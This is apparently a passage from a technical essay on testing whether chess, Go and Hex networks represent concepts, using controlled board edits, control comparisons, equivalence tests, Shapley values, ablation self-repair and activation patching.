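A Δ of 0.05 is thus weak evidence for anything on a pawnless board, because the evaluation of one board in five changes that much when the board is turned around. A Δ of 0.5 on a randomly chosen board is much harder to dismiss. But 0.09% of 200,000 boards is still about 180, and someone who looks through thousands of positions for a striking pair may well pick one of them. Fluri and colleagues also searched for such boards with a genetic algorithm that kept and recombined the worst cases. At 1,600 nodes, differences above 0.5 appeared in 0.2% to 0.5% of the boards it tried, compared with 0.05% of random ones.

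The gap between 20.2% and 0.4% does not show that rotation is fifty times as disruptive as colour mirroring. For each pawnless board, the experimenters tried seven rotations and reflections and recorded the largest difference, so each board had seven chances to fail. Those boards were also less like the games that Leela trained on. Networks of AlphaZero's type usually receive the board from the point of view of the player to move, so a position and its colour-mirrored version produce almost the same input, whether or not the network has been trained. Colour mirroring is therefore too easy a test to show how much the score would move if a bishop became a knight. Neutral edits that resemble the concept edit and start from the same positions give a better measure.

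How much an evaluation changes also depends on the evaluator. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to score chess positions in hundredths of a pawn. The test included 500 pairs of pawnless positions that differed only by a half-turn of the board. Each model scored the two positions within three pawns of each other in at most 10.6% of the pairs. The models often called the rotated position illegal, although it was legal. When an evaluator is this inconsistent, a one-pawn change after an edit supports no conclusion about a concept.

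### The network alone or the whole program

More search makes Leela's scores more consistent. For the recommended-move rule, Fluri and colleagues repeated the test with different search budgets:

| Search nodes | Above 0.05 | Above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 11.2% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% |

One objection to the study is that even 3,200 nodes is very little search. In one of the published failures, Leela gave very different scores to a position and its mirror image. With about 12,000 nodes, which takes a few seconds on a home computer, a similar version of Leela finds the winning rook move in both. The objection originally included the claim that Leela is not superhuman at the budgets tested, but that was probably wrong, since one estimate puts a 2021 version at about 3000 Elo with only 100 nodes.

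The rest of the objection is correct about the program, since someone who analyses a game with Leela will rarely see this error. It does not apply to a claim about the network, because searching longer does not change the network's weights. The program can also be much stronger than the network alone. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that one small chess network reached 1,658 Elo on its benchmark without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move.

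Search can also create a difference. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues) gives an example from a Magnus Carlsen game. Stockfish, searching 20 half-moves ahead, scored the position at +0.66 for White. After colour mirroring, the score should have been −0.66, but it was −2.17. At depths of 19 and 21, the two scores agreed within the study's tolerance.

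The cause is often the order in which Stockfish considers the legal moves. Mirroring the board changes this order, which affects which lines the alpha-beta search skips. Martin and colleagues altered the program so that it considered corresponding moves in the same order on both boards. At a depth of 10, 95% of the differences in random positions and about 64% in positions from real games then disappeared. Differences that disappear when the order is matched cannot come from what the network has learned. At a depth of 20, only 10% and 5% disappeared, respectively, though about half shrank to less than 0.4. In each of 200 sampled realistic positions, the mismatch stopped appearing beyond some depth.

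An experimenter testing a claim about the network should therefore read V directly and accept that neutral edits will change it more. For a claim about the program, they should take scores from several search depths, because a Δ that appears at only one depth may be an accident of the search.

### Meaningless stones in Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A stone added deep inside settled territory usually achieves nothing, so it is a natural neutral edit. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues added one or two such stones to positions from 99 games and looked for cases where a Go network's output became badly wrong.

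A dead cell in Hex is irrelevant by definition, but deciding whether a stone matters in Go takes judgment. Lan and colleagues used KataGo, the strongest of the four programs in the study, as an "examiner", with a search of 800 simulations. They called a stone meaningless if it changed the examiner's score by no more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

The examiner's own network might also misjudge the edited board, so the experimenters gave it a hint. They made it evaluate the result of playing a*, its best move on the original board, and used the higher of two scores:

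V(x′) = max(score of x′, score of x′ after a*),

with both scores taken from the side of the player about to move. If the original best move still works, the examiner cannot miss it.

An attack on a network's value head succeeded if the network's score was within 0.15 of the examiner's on the original board and at least 0.5 away on the edited one. Against the four networks without search, adding one stone was enough in 90% to 100% of games, and adding two was enough in 98% to 100%. More search made the attacks succeed less often, but only gradually. In 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself, the two-stone attack on KataGo succeeded in all of them with one simulation, in 89% with 25 and in 58% with 50.

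These percentages count games in which the search found at least one failure. Each game offered about 600,000 edited boards on average, and the attack on KataGo's value head typically tried about 6,000 of them before it succeeded. A typical meaningless stone therefore disturbs the evaluation far less than the success rates suggest. The study still gives strong reason not to draw conclusions from a single pair of positions, because nearly every game contains a pair with an equally large Δ and no relevant difference between the boards.

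People reached the same verdicts as the examiner in most cases. This check is useful because the examiner shares a network with one of the programs under attack, which could make it a weak judge. Three amateur players reviewed 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90, and accepted the other 10 after longer discussion. They also recognized the new move as a mistake in every example from a network without search, and in 70% of those from programs that searched.

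Some of the added stones' effect on the policy head came from the move history. Networks of this type receive the recent moves as well as the board position, and the added stones had become the latest moves. Lan and colleagues averaged KataGo's move probabilities over two versions of the history, one of which had an earlier move last. This reduced the policy attack's success rate from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with two.

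### When the edit itself disturbs the network

Distribution shift is a plausible explanation for many of the errors in these Go positions, because players seldom waste moves inside settled territory. The problem affects any method that edits inputs. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with an earlier result in which a network that reads handwritten digits classified an image of random noise with 91% confidence.

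An edit aimed at exactly the right features can still have this problem. *NICE* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested such edits on graph networks, which process things such as molecules as points joined by connections. Each connection carries a message, a list of numbers, between two points. To find out which connections matter, researchers commonly multiply some messages by a number between 0 and 1 and see whether the prediction changes. Luo and colleagues used data for which they knew the correct explanation, so they knew exactly which connections to suppress. The network's internal activity still moved away from its normal range.

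Suppressing a message removes its information and also makes the total signal smaller. If the suppressed connections carry a tenth of a layer's total squared message size, at most nine tenths is left, and the loss accumulates from layer to layer. A changed prediction then reflects both the missing information and the unusually weak signal. Luo and colleagues instead replace each message with random noise of the same size, which removes the information but keeps the signal at its usual strength on average.

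Chess networks have a different design, so the effect may not be the same size in them. Deleting a piece can still cause the same confusion, because it reduces the number of pieces in the input and also removes whatever that piece contributed to the concept. This is another reason to replace a piece instead of deleting it.

Qiu and colleagues propose giving less weight to unnatural inputs. Their method gives each edited image a score from 0 to 1, estimating how closely it resembles the training data, and multiplies the network's output by that score. Someone testing a chess evaluator could similarly give more weight to edited positions whose combinations of pieces are common in real games. This reduces the influence of the strangest positions but doesn't correct the network's evaluations of them.

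A network's outputs on unfamiliar positions can still be useful. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) found that a chess network still followed the rules on boards very unlike its training data, although it adapted its strategy only partly. An evaluator may likewise handle some aspects of a strange position well and others badly, so each experiment has to measure how much the unfamiliarity disturbs the evaluation.

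### Subtracting the effect of a control edit

A control edit provides that measurement. If the experimenter makes n concept edits and m control edits, the estimated effect of the concept is

D = (1/n) Σ Δ_concept − (1/m) Σ Δ_control,

or the mean change under concept edits minus the mean change under control edits.

The bishop pair allows a close match between the concept edit and its control. In positions where White has two bishops on squares of different colours and no knights, the concept edit replaces one bishop with a knight. The control replaces the same bishop on the same square, but starts from a position where the other bishop has already been replaced with a knight, so it doesn't break up a pair. White never has more than two knights, so the material is not especially strange.

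The following numbers are invented. The evaluator returns an expected result from −1 to +1, and every position starts roughly level.

| Position | Δ, concept edit | Δ, control edit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.11 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| 3 | −0.14 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| 4 | −0.07 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| 5 | +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| 6 | −0.09 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Mean | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

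Without the control, the experimenter would have reported an effect of −0.07. But the score falls by 0.03 on average even when there is no pair to break up, so D is −0.04. Six positions are also too few to rule out an effect of zero, because a standard 95% confidence interval for D runs from about −0.08 to just above zero. Sixty positions with the same mean and spread would narrow the interval to about −0.05 to −0.03.

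The mean of the control changes can hide large errors. Two control edits with Δ of +0.3 and −0.3 average to zero, although the evaluator is unreliable on those positions. The experimenter should therefore report the spread of the changes as well as the mean.

Subtraction removes only what the two edits have in common. Here, the control edit leaves White with two knights and the concept edit leaves one. If the evaluator specifically penalizes having two knights, the control changes will be too negative and D will underestimate the effect of the bishop pair. A second kind of control, with different side effects, can reveal such a problem. Calculating D from deep-search scores of the same positions also helps, because the bishop pair may be worth more or less in them than the experimenter assumed.

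One can also keep the edit and change the network. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image, so the watermark helped to predict the answer. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third it was absent. They then applied five popular methods for estimating how much each part of an image contributes to the output. All five highlighted the watermark however the classifier had been trained. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, while whether the watermark had been informative during training explained at most 3%.

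If Clark and colleagues had examined only the classifiers trained on the informative watermark, the highlighting would have seemed to show what those classifiers had learned. The equivalent control for a chess evaluator is a network of the same design that would not be expected to contain the concept, such as one with random weights. If D is similar in both networks, it is not evidence of anything the trained network learned.

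### Scores near a certain win or loss

Because AlphaZero's value head ends in tanh, a concept changes the score less when one side is already winning. If z is the number that goes into tanh and v is the score that comes out, a small change in z changes v by about (1 − v²) times as much. That factor is 1 in a level position, 0.19 when v is 0.9, and 0.02 when v is 0.99.

This compression can make a concept seem to have an effect when it has none. Suppose that every bishop-for-knight swap lowers z by 0.2, whether or not White had the bishop pair. If the concept edits start from level positions, v falls from 0 to −0.197. If the control edits start from winning positions where z is 2, v falls only from 0.964 to 0.947. D is then −0.18, even though both edits lower z by the same amount. The concept and control edits therefore need to start from positions with similar scores.

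Another option is to undo the compression with

z = ½ ln((1 + v)/(1 − v)).

When v falls from 0.10 to 0.05, z falls by 0.05, but when v falls from 0.95 to 0.92, z falls by 0.24. The second edit had almost five times the internal effect, even though its Δ was smaller. But when the result is almost certain, the formula magnifies trivial differences. A step from 0.9990 to 0.9995 in v changes z by 0.35, so it is usually safer to use level positions than to apply the correction.

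Scores in pawns have the opposite problem of exaggerating differences between positions that are already won. Fluri and colleagues therefore converted Stockfish's pawn scores to expected results before looking for inconsistencies. The converted scores still aren't directly comparable with Leela's, because Stockfish returns +1 when its estimated chance of winning is high enough, whereas Leela does so only when it has found a forced checkmate. This inflates some of Stockfish's differences.

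### A stone on the ladder's path

A study of Leela Zero, a Go program that closely follows AlphaGo Zero, has a much cleaner design than most edit experiments. It concerns the *ladder*, a chase that most beginners learn early. A group of connected stones in Go needs at least one adjacent empty point, called a liberty, to stay on the board. In a ladder, the attacker leaves a group with one liberty, the defender extends the group to gain another, and the attacker takes one away again. The chase runs diagonally across the board until it reaches the edge, where the attacker captures the group. If one of the defender's stones, called a *ladder breaker*, already stands on the path, the group connects to it and escapes.

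Adding a breaker is a small edit that makes continuing the ladder a bad move. A person can check this without an engine by following the forced moves to the end. Some Go programs, including KataGo, receive the outcomes of ladders as part of their input. Leela Zero receives only the stones from recent turns and whose turn it is, so it has to work out ladder outcomes itself.

The experimenters made 50 pairs of boards, with and without a breaker, and varied the positions of the ladder and the breaker. They measured the policy head's log probability for the move that continues the ladder. It averaged −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one, which correspond to probabilities of 39.7% and 3.4%.

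They then used activation patching to find where this difference arose. Leela Zero has 40 layers, each with 256 *channels*, which are grids of numbers the same size as the board. The experimenters ran the network on a board without a breaker, but overwrote chosen channels with their values from the board with one. If L is the log probability of the ladder move, the effect of a patch is

(L_patched − L_without) / (L_with − L_without),

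so 0 means that the patch did nothing and 1 means that it reproduced the whole effect of the breaker.

Patching channel 118 in the first five layers gave 0.799, while the next most important channel gave 0.157. Overwriting the 1,805 numbers in channel 118 across those layers reduced the probability of the ladder move to roughly 6%, even though no breaker was on the board.

The timing fits this account. Information in Leela Zero can travel at most two points across the board per layer, so in one of the example positions it needed at least four layers to get from the breaker to the place where the attacker had to move. Channel 118 already differed sharply between the two boards by the fifth layer, so the network was using the breaker almost as soon as its design allowed.

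In a further edit, the experimenters moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no ladder. The policy head's output changed completely, but channel 118 stayed nearly the same, so the channel does not detect ladders. It appears to record whether a defending stone lies along a certain diagonal, and later layers appear to use this information when there is a ladder to continue. The channel covers only one of the four directions in which a ladder can run, and each of the others seems to have a similar channel.

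The 50 pairs alone would not rule out that any extra stone makes the ladder move less likely, and Lan and colleagues' results are a reason to take this explanation seriously. The patching makes it less plausible, because most of the effect passes through a channel that responds to a stone in the relevant place. A good control would put the same stone far from the ladder's path, where it cannot help the defender.

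The result applies to simple ladders. Leela Zero evaluated them less accurately when the chase had just begun or had gone on for a long time, perhaps because strong players rarely play ladders out and long ones seldom appear in training. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested ladder recognition more broadly by adding a new output to trained Go networks and training only that output to predict whether the defender escapes. On 166,500 ladder patterns, networks of AlphaZero's type had difficulty recognising ladders fully. Networks with transformer blocks, which pass information directly between distant parts of the board, did considerably better.

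## When the evaluation does not change: absent, redundant or irrelevant

Replacing one of White's two bishops with a knight sometimes barely changes an evaluator's score. This could mean that the evaluator lacks the concept of the bishop pair, but an experimenter can conclude that only after confirming that the score really did stay the same and then ruling out other explanations.

### Establishing that nothing changed

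The six invented positions in the bishop-pair experiment gave an effect D of −0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to just above zero. The interval includes zero, so the effect is not statistically significant. But the interval also includes an effect about twice the estimate, so the experiment was too small to show whether there is an effect.

An *equivalence test* asks instead whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. The experimenter first fixes a margin δ, the smallest effect that would matter, and then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true effect is at least that large in either direction. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, describe the standard procedure, which combines two one-sided tests:

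(D + δ)/SE > t and (D − δ)/SE < −t,

where SE is the standard error of D and t is the critical value for a one-sided test at the 5% level. Both conditions hold exactly when the interval D ± t·SE lies between −δ and +δ. This is a 90% interval, not the usual 95% one, because each of the two tests has its own 5% error rate, as *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains.

The table applies the test to the invented data, and to 60 positions with the same mean and spread.

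| Positions | 90% interval for D | Margin of 0.02 | Margin of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.074 to −0.006 | Undecided | Undecided |
| 60 | −0.049 to −0.031 | Large enough to matter | Too small to matter |

With 60 positions, the effect clearly differs from zero, and whether it counts as negligible depends on the margin. The margin can be based on the change that correct play would justify. If a deep search of the same positions gives a D of −0.10, a margin of 0.05 corresponds to half of the bishop pair's proper weight. Passing the test then supports the claim that the evaluator gives the pair less than half its proper weight, which is weaker than the claim that it gives the pair no weight.

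The margin also determines how many positions the experiment needs. If the true effect is exactly zero, the chance of passing the test reaches 80% at roughly

n = 8.6 s²/δ²

positions, where s is the standard deviation of the differences between concept and control edits. In the invented data s is 0.041, so a margin of 0.02 needs about 37 positions and a margin of 0.01 needs about 150.

Very small experiments almost never pass an equivalence test. Knopov and Shvai describe a comparison of two training methods whose average scores on a detection task were within 0.006 of each other. With a margin of 0.01 and two training runs per method, the chance of establishing equivalence was about 3%. Raising it to 80% would have taken 12 runs per method, even if the methods were identical.

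Their analysis also separates uncertainty about one trained network from variation between networks trained in the same way. More test items reduce the first, but measuring the second requires more training runs. Testing one network on a thousand chess positions can therefore support a null result about that network, but not the claim that networks of its type fail to learn the bishop pair.

A margin calculated from the data supports a weaker conclusion than one fixed in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each of its null results would have passed. It takes these margins to rule out larger effects, not to show that the remaining effect is negligible. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) also reports the smallest margin its data support, and notes that with more than 11,000 trials, even an effect far too small to matter would differ significantly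 from zero.

Equivalence tests often show that null results in other fields are inconclusive. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) applied these tests to results from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology and, in 11 of the studies, found no evidence for either the presence or the absence of the effect.

A result from a chess network shows how much the interpretation of a null result can depend on the equivalence margin. Maia-3 takes a player's rating as an input, and *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* measured how far the computation behind a move shifts to deeper layers as that rating rises. For 12 of the 13 puzzle themes, the shift was larger for the solution than for the best other move, by 0.08 to 0.30 layers on average. For sacrifices, the difference was 0.012 layers, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to +0.063, which the paper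 accurately describes as indistinguishable from zero. The matching 90% interval runs from about −0.03 to +0.055, so the result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.1 layers but fail one with a margin of 0.05.

D is an average, so it can hide large individual changes, just as the mean of the control edits can. The experimenter should also report how many individual changes exceed the margin.

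### The concept made no difference in that position

An evaluator can use a concept correctly and still return the same score, because the concept does not affect the result of every position. In one of Spinnato's examples, White can force checkmate in two moves. His method assigns 0.31 of White's winning chances to the queen and only 0.02 to the knight. In the main line, Black captures the knight and White gives checkmate on the next move. The knight's low value is reasonable here and is not evidence that the engine undervalues knights in general.

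When Δ* is zero, an evaluator with the concept and an evaluator without it should both return a Δ of zero, so the result cannot distinguish them. The experimenter needs positions in which a deep search finds that removing the concept lowers the position's value by clearly more than the margin. They should select these positions before looking at the evaluator's scores, or they may keep only the pairs that support their conclusion.

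### Two effects cancelled

Spinnato's paper gives a full set of scores for another position, in which White has a king and rooks on e3 and e4, Black has a king and a queen, and it is White's move. The table gives White's chance of winning, converted from the engine's score, when different pieces are removed.

| White's rooks | Black has a queen | Black has no queen |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 50% | 99.7% |
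| Only the e4 rook | 27.7% | 98.3% |
| Only the e3 rook | 28.3% | 98% |
| Neither | 1.7% | 50% |

Removing the queen alone raises White's chances by 49.7 percentage points, and removing both rooks lowers them by 48.3. Removing all three pieces leaves the score at 50%, so that comparison alone could wrongly suggest that the engine ignores rooks and queens.

When two effects cancel in a concept test, one of them is usually a side effect of the edit. Suppose losing the bishop pair lowers the score by 0.06, but the new knight stands on an excellent central square, which raises it by 0.06, so Δ is zero. The matched control from the previous section reveals the cancellation because it puts a knight on the same square without breaking up a pair. The control edit gives +0.06, so D is 0 − 0.06 = −0.06. Without a matched control, the experimenter can repeat the edit with the knight on several squares,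 since the two effects are unlikely to balance on all of them.

### The information was also available elsewhere

The right-hand column of the same table illustrates redundancy. When Black has no queen, removing either rook lowers White's evaluation by less than two percentage points, because the other rook is enough to win. Removing both lowers it by almost 50.

The same thing can happen with features inside an evaluator. In the earlier bishop-pair example, the evaluator adds a bonus if either its count of White's bishops or its feature for diagonals of both colours is active. If that bonus is 0.3, switching off either feature alone doesn't change the score, but switching off both lowers it by 0.3.

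*Shapley values* share credit in such cases. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. A feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over every possible order of introducing the features. The bishop count adds 0.3 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.15, and so is the diagonal feature's.

This corrects the impression that neither feature matters, but it does not show that they are redundant. The table compares three ways two features could produce the same bonus of 0.3.

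| How the features combine | Remove one | Remove both | Start with neither and restore one | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0.15 |
| Each adds half | −0.15 | −0.3 | +0.15 | 0.15 |
| Both are necessary | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls these combinations OR, ADDER and AND gates. Removing one input at a time cannot find all the inputs of an OR gate, and restoring one at a time cannot find all the inputs of an AND gate, so the researchers combine the two procedures. In the language models they studied, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function.

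Spinnato's method, an adaptation of a general technique called SHAP, calculates Shapley values for the pieces on a chessboard. The value of piece i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S with i) − f(S)],

where n is the number of pieces apart from the kings, S runs over every set of those pieces that leaves out i, and f(S) is White's chance of winning when only the kings and the pieces in S are on the board. For the e4 rook, the table of rooks and queens contains everything the formula needs. The rook adds 48.3 points to the bare kings, 1.7 alongside the other rook, 26.0 against the queen, and 21.7 when both other pieces are present. The weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the total is about 28 points. The e3 rook also gets +28 and the queen gets −56. These values add up to zero because the full position and the bare kings both score 50%.

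The method's drawback is that it has to score many unnatural positions. With n pieces there are 2ⁿ boards, which is 16,384 for 14 pieces and more than a billion for 30. Spinnato puts the practical limit at around 14 pieces, which take about five minutes on a laptop.

The formula also gives the same total weight to every number of missing pieces. An edit experiment compares the actual position with and without one piece. With 14 pieces, that comparison gets only a fourteenth of the weight in the piece's Shapley value, and half of the weight goes to boards where at least seven of the other 13 pieces are missing. Spinnato therefore warns that a piece's Shapley value is not the change that removing it would cause. A more useful test of redundancy is to remove the first cue alone, the second alone, and both together.

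### Backups inside the network

The two rooks are redundant in the position, because White wins with either one alone. Δ* is close to zero when one rook is removed, so an accurate evaluator's output should hardly change. The bishop count and the diagonal feature are redundant inside the evaluator, which still adds the bishop-pair bonus after White has lost the pair.

Different kinds of redundancy can keep an edit and an ablation from revealing a concept. If a network computes exactly the same concept in two places, an edit to the board changes both copies, but an ablation can remove one and leave the other working, so duplication can easily hide the concept only in the ablation. An edit fails to reveal the concept only when one route relies on something the edit left in place, such as the queen's diagonal.

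Later layers can also compensate for an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual sentences. They replaced the output of one attention layer, which moves information between words, with that layer's output on other sentences. A later attention layer then contributed more to the model's leading answer, and some late layers that normally reduce that answer's score reduced it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost score.

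An earlier explanation for such backups was *dropout*, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, but this model was trained without it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found the effect in several families of models when individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, were ablated. The compensation was incomplete on average, varied a lot between prompts and sometimes exceeded what the ablation had removed.

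Compensation of this kind can make important components look nearly useless. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, an older language model. The model has to complete a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives a drink to someone, and three attention heads help to produce "Mary". "Mary" scores 2.57 higher than "John", and ablating the three heads changes this lead by only 0.28. Ablating them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

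Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can be impossible to distinguish from an irrelevant component while the network is intact. Both can have the same activations and no effect when ablated, and the difference appears only after the main components are removed. Their method therefore ablates each candidate head with the main heads in place and again without them, and ranks candidates by how much their effect grows. It ranks a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact network.

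An ablation can have a small effect even when the network contains no backup. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent repair often occurs because components that were already opposing the ablated signal stop doing so. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false, and changed the signal from a key neuron in steps instead of deleting it. The contribution of a backup that switches on after a loss should stay flat at first and then rise. But in 68 of 81 downstream components, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the signal, and 52 of these worked against the signal.

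Suppose a component adds 1.0 to a score and also causes a later layer to subtract 0.7. Ablating the component removes both effects, so the score falls by only 0.3. An experimenter might wrongly infer that a second copy of the information supplied the missing 0.7.

Ahmad and colleagues mainly tested one task with a one-word answer, and other results suggest that both mechanisms occur. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten attention heads one at a time from a language model with 410 million parameters. The backup response grew while suppression by other heads fell almost to zero. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other's output in five of seven model families, even when the network is undamaged and running normally.

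Some functions may have no substantial backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the connections that four models used for animacy and then repeated the search that had found them. The second search found almost nothing that could do the same job, although it could have missed a backup spread thinly across the network.

All these results come from language models, and compensation may be stronger or weaker in game networks. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports ablating attention heads in Leela that specialise in how one type of piece moves. This cut the log odds of the best move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, whereas ablating the heads for other types of piece had little effect. The paper adds that many heads without this specialism are probably involved in looking ahead too. A smaller effect in the remaining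 puzzles is therefore weak evidence that the network did not look ahead in them.

### What failing a Hex test means

In their behavioural tests, Lovering and colleagues try to rule out irrelevance by giving the agent's mistakes serious consequences. The tests cover nine patterns on a 9×9 board, with 100 boards for each pattern. One pattern is the *bridge*, two stones of the same colour with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other and connect the stones.

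To build a bridge test, Lovering and colleagues put the pattern in a random place and connected it to the player's two edges. They connected the opponent's stones to the opponent's edges, right up to the bridge, so that breaking through would win the game for the opponent. They also added the random stones needed to make the position valid. The opponent plays into the bridge, and the agent passes the test if it makes the connecting reply and wins.

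Seven of the nine patterns have forced tests of this kind. The other two are dead cells and *captured* cells, which one player effectively owns because that player has a reply that makes any intrusion useless. Neither player should fill either kind of cell, so the agent plays both sides until the game ends and fails the test if it ever plays in one.

Lovering and colleagues take a pass to mean that the agent can use the pattern to win in a forced situation, and a failure to mean that it cannot use the pattern. They acknowledge that a pass does not establish that the agent has the concept, partly because an agent could pass every forced test by blocking a chain that is about to win. Even a perfect score on 100 boards is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Lovering and colleagues go further on failure, writing that if a model still fails in such a simplified situation,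 this is "good evidence that the concept is not represented".

In the forced tests a wrong move loses, so consistent failure would be good evidence that the agent does not use the pattern on these boards. Even so, it would not show that the network doesn't represent the pattern. The agent could encode the pattern but choose its move on some other basis, or the random stones could make the boards too unlike the games it trained on. Finding out whether the network represents the pattern requires examining its activations, and probes did detect dead cells there, though less clearly than most other patterns.

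Failing a test on dead cells may also have no effect on whether the agent wins. The agent filled cells it should have left alone in about 25% of the tests, but its training rewarded only winning, no matter how long it took. In one endgame from its own play, Black was certain to win, and the network gave most of Black's moves a value above 0.98. The agent took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. The losing side has no reason to avoid wasted moves either, because every move loses against correct play.

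A variation of the forced tests supports this explanation. When Lovering and colleagues left out the opponent's connections to the edges, a slow move no longer lost the game, and the agent passed the tests less often. The agent and the patterns were the same, so the extra failures do not show that it had not learned the patterns. The 25% therefore cannot be read as the share of dead cells that the agent fails to recognise.

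A better test would use boards where the side to move is winning but loses if it wastes one move. If the agent stopped filling dead cells on these boards, indifference would be the likely explanation for the original failures. This result would not prove that the agent recognises dead cells, because it could pass just by finding the winning move.

The value head allows a more direct test. The experimenter adds a stone to a dead cell, and in a matched trial adds one to a nearby cell where it changes who wins. If the network uses the concept of a dead cell, its evaluation should stay the same in the first trial and change in the second. Here an unchanged evaluation in the first trial is evidence that the network has the concept, and an equivalence test is the right way to show that the evaluation is unchanged.

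### How much one null result tells us

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation after a null result:

P(explanation | null) = P(null | explanation) × P(explanation) / P(null).

The numbers in the following table are illustrative. In the example, someone removes the bishop pair from one kind of position, without checking Δ* or using a control edit, and the score stays within the margin.

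| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of a null | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept is absent | 30% | 90% | 38% |
| Used, but irrelevant in these positions | 15% | 90% | 19% |
| Used, but cancelled by a side effect | 10% | 80% | 11% |
| Used, but another cue gives the same information | 15% | 85% | 18% |
| Overridden, or masked by an unfamiliar position | 10% | 80% | 11% |
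| Used, with an effect the test should detect | 20% | 10% | 3% |

The null result nearly eliminates the last explanation, but the probability that the concept is absent rises only from 30% to 38%. A null result is about equally likely under each of the first five explanations, so it hardly changes their relative probabilities.

Repeating the same design helps little. Even if the results were independent, ten nulls would raise the probability of absence to only about 50%. Irrelevance would account for another 25%, because each null is equally likely under absence and irrelevance, so repetition never changes the ratio between their probabilities.

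A different second experiment distinguishes much better between these explanations. Suppose the experimenter chooses positions where a deep search confirms that the bishop pair matters, adds matched controls, and also removes the diagonal cue. The probability of a null result is then 10% if the concept was irrelevant in the first positions, 20% if a side effect had cancelled it, and 15% if another cue had replaced it. The probabilities of a null under the other explanations stay the same. A second null raises the probability of absence from 38% to 68%, while irrelevance, cancellation and redundancy fall to about 4% or 5% each. Overriding or masking rises from 11% to 18% and becomes the main alternative, because the second experiment was not designed to expose it.

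## When the network finds the answer and outputs another

The redesigned bishop-pair experiment left an 18% chance that something overrode the concept or that an unfamiliar position masked it. Further edits help with the first possibility only if the experimenter can guess what outweighs the concept. Otherwise, they have to find the concept inside the network and trace it towards the output. Two studies of Leela Chess Zero did this for the later moves of a winning combination.

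### Future moves inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* examines whether Leela's policy head takes later moves into account when choosing the current one. In one of its puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a White rook checkmates on h4. The paper counts each player's turn separately, so the rook move is the "third move". A network might play the knight move because such sacrifices often work, or because it represents the rook move that follows.

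This version of Leela keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Each of its 15 layers has an attention sublayer, which moves information between squares, and a feed-forward sublayer, which processes each square separately. The experimenters could therefore look for information about the third move in the activations for particular squares.

They started from 900,000 online puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a much smaller Leela network did not. For each one, they generated a few hundred edited positions by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. An edit qualified if it reduced Leela's probability for the solution to below 10% but reduced the small network's log odds for the solution, ln(p/(1 − p)), by no more than 0.2. They also rejected edits that clearly improved the position for the player to move, since a new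 opportunity elsewhere would also make the solution less attractive. From the remaining edits, they chose the one that changed the small network's move probabilities least.

An enemy pawn that attacks g6 would make both networks less likely to play the knight move, so this procedure removes many edits that work for obvious reasons. Because it selects edits for their large effect on Leela, they are useful for finding where Leela stores information but can't show how sensitive Leela is to edits in general.

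The experimenters then ran Leela on the original puzzle and patched in one square's activations at one layer from the edited version. The edited square mattered most in early layers, and the first move's destination mattered most in late layers. In the layers between, patching the third move's destination had an unusually large effect. At layer 10, it lowered the log odds of the solution by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any remaining square averaged 0.55.

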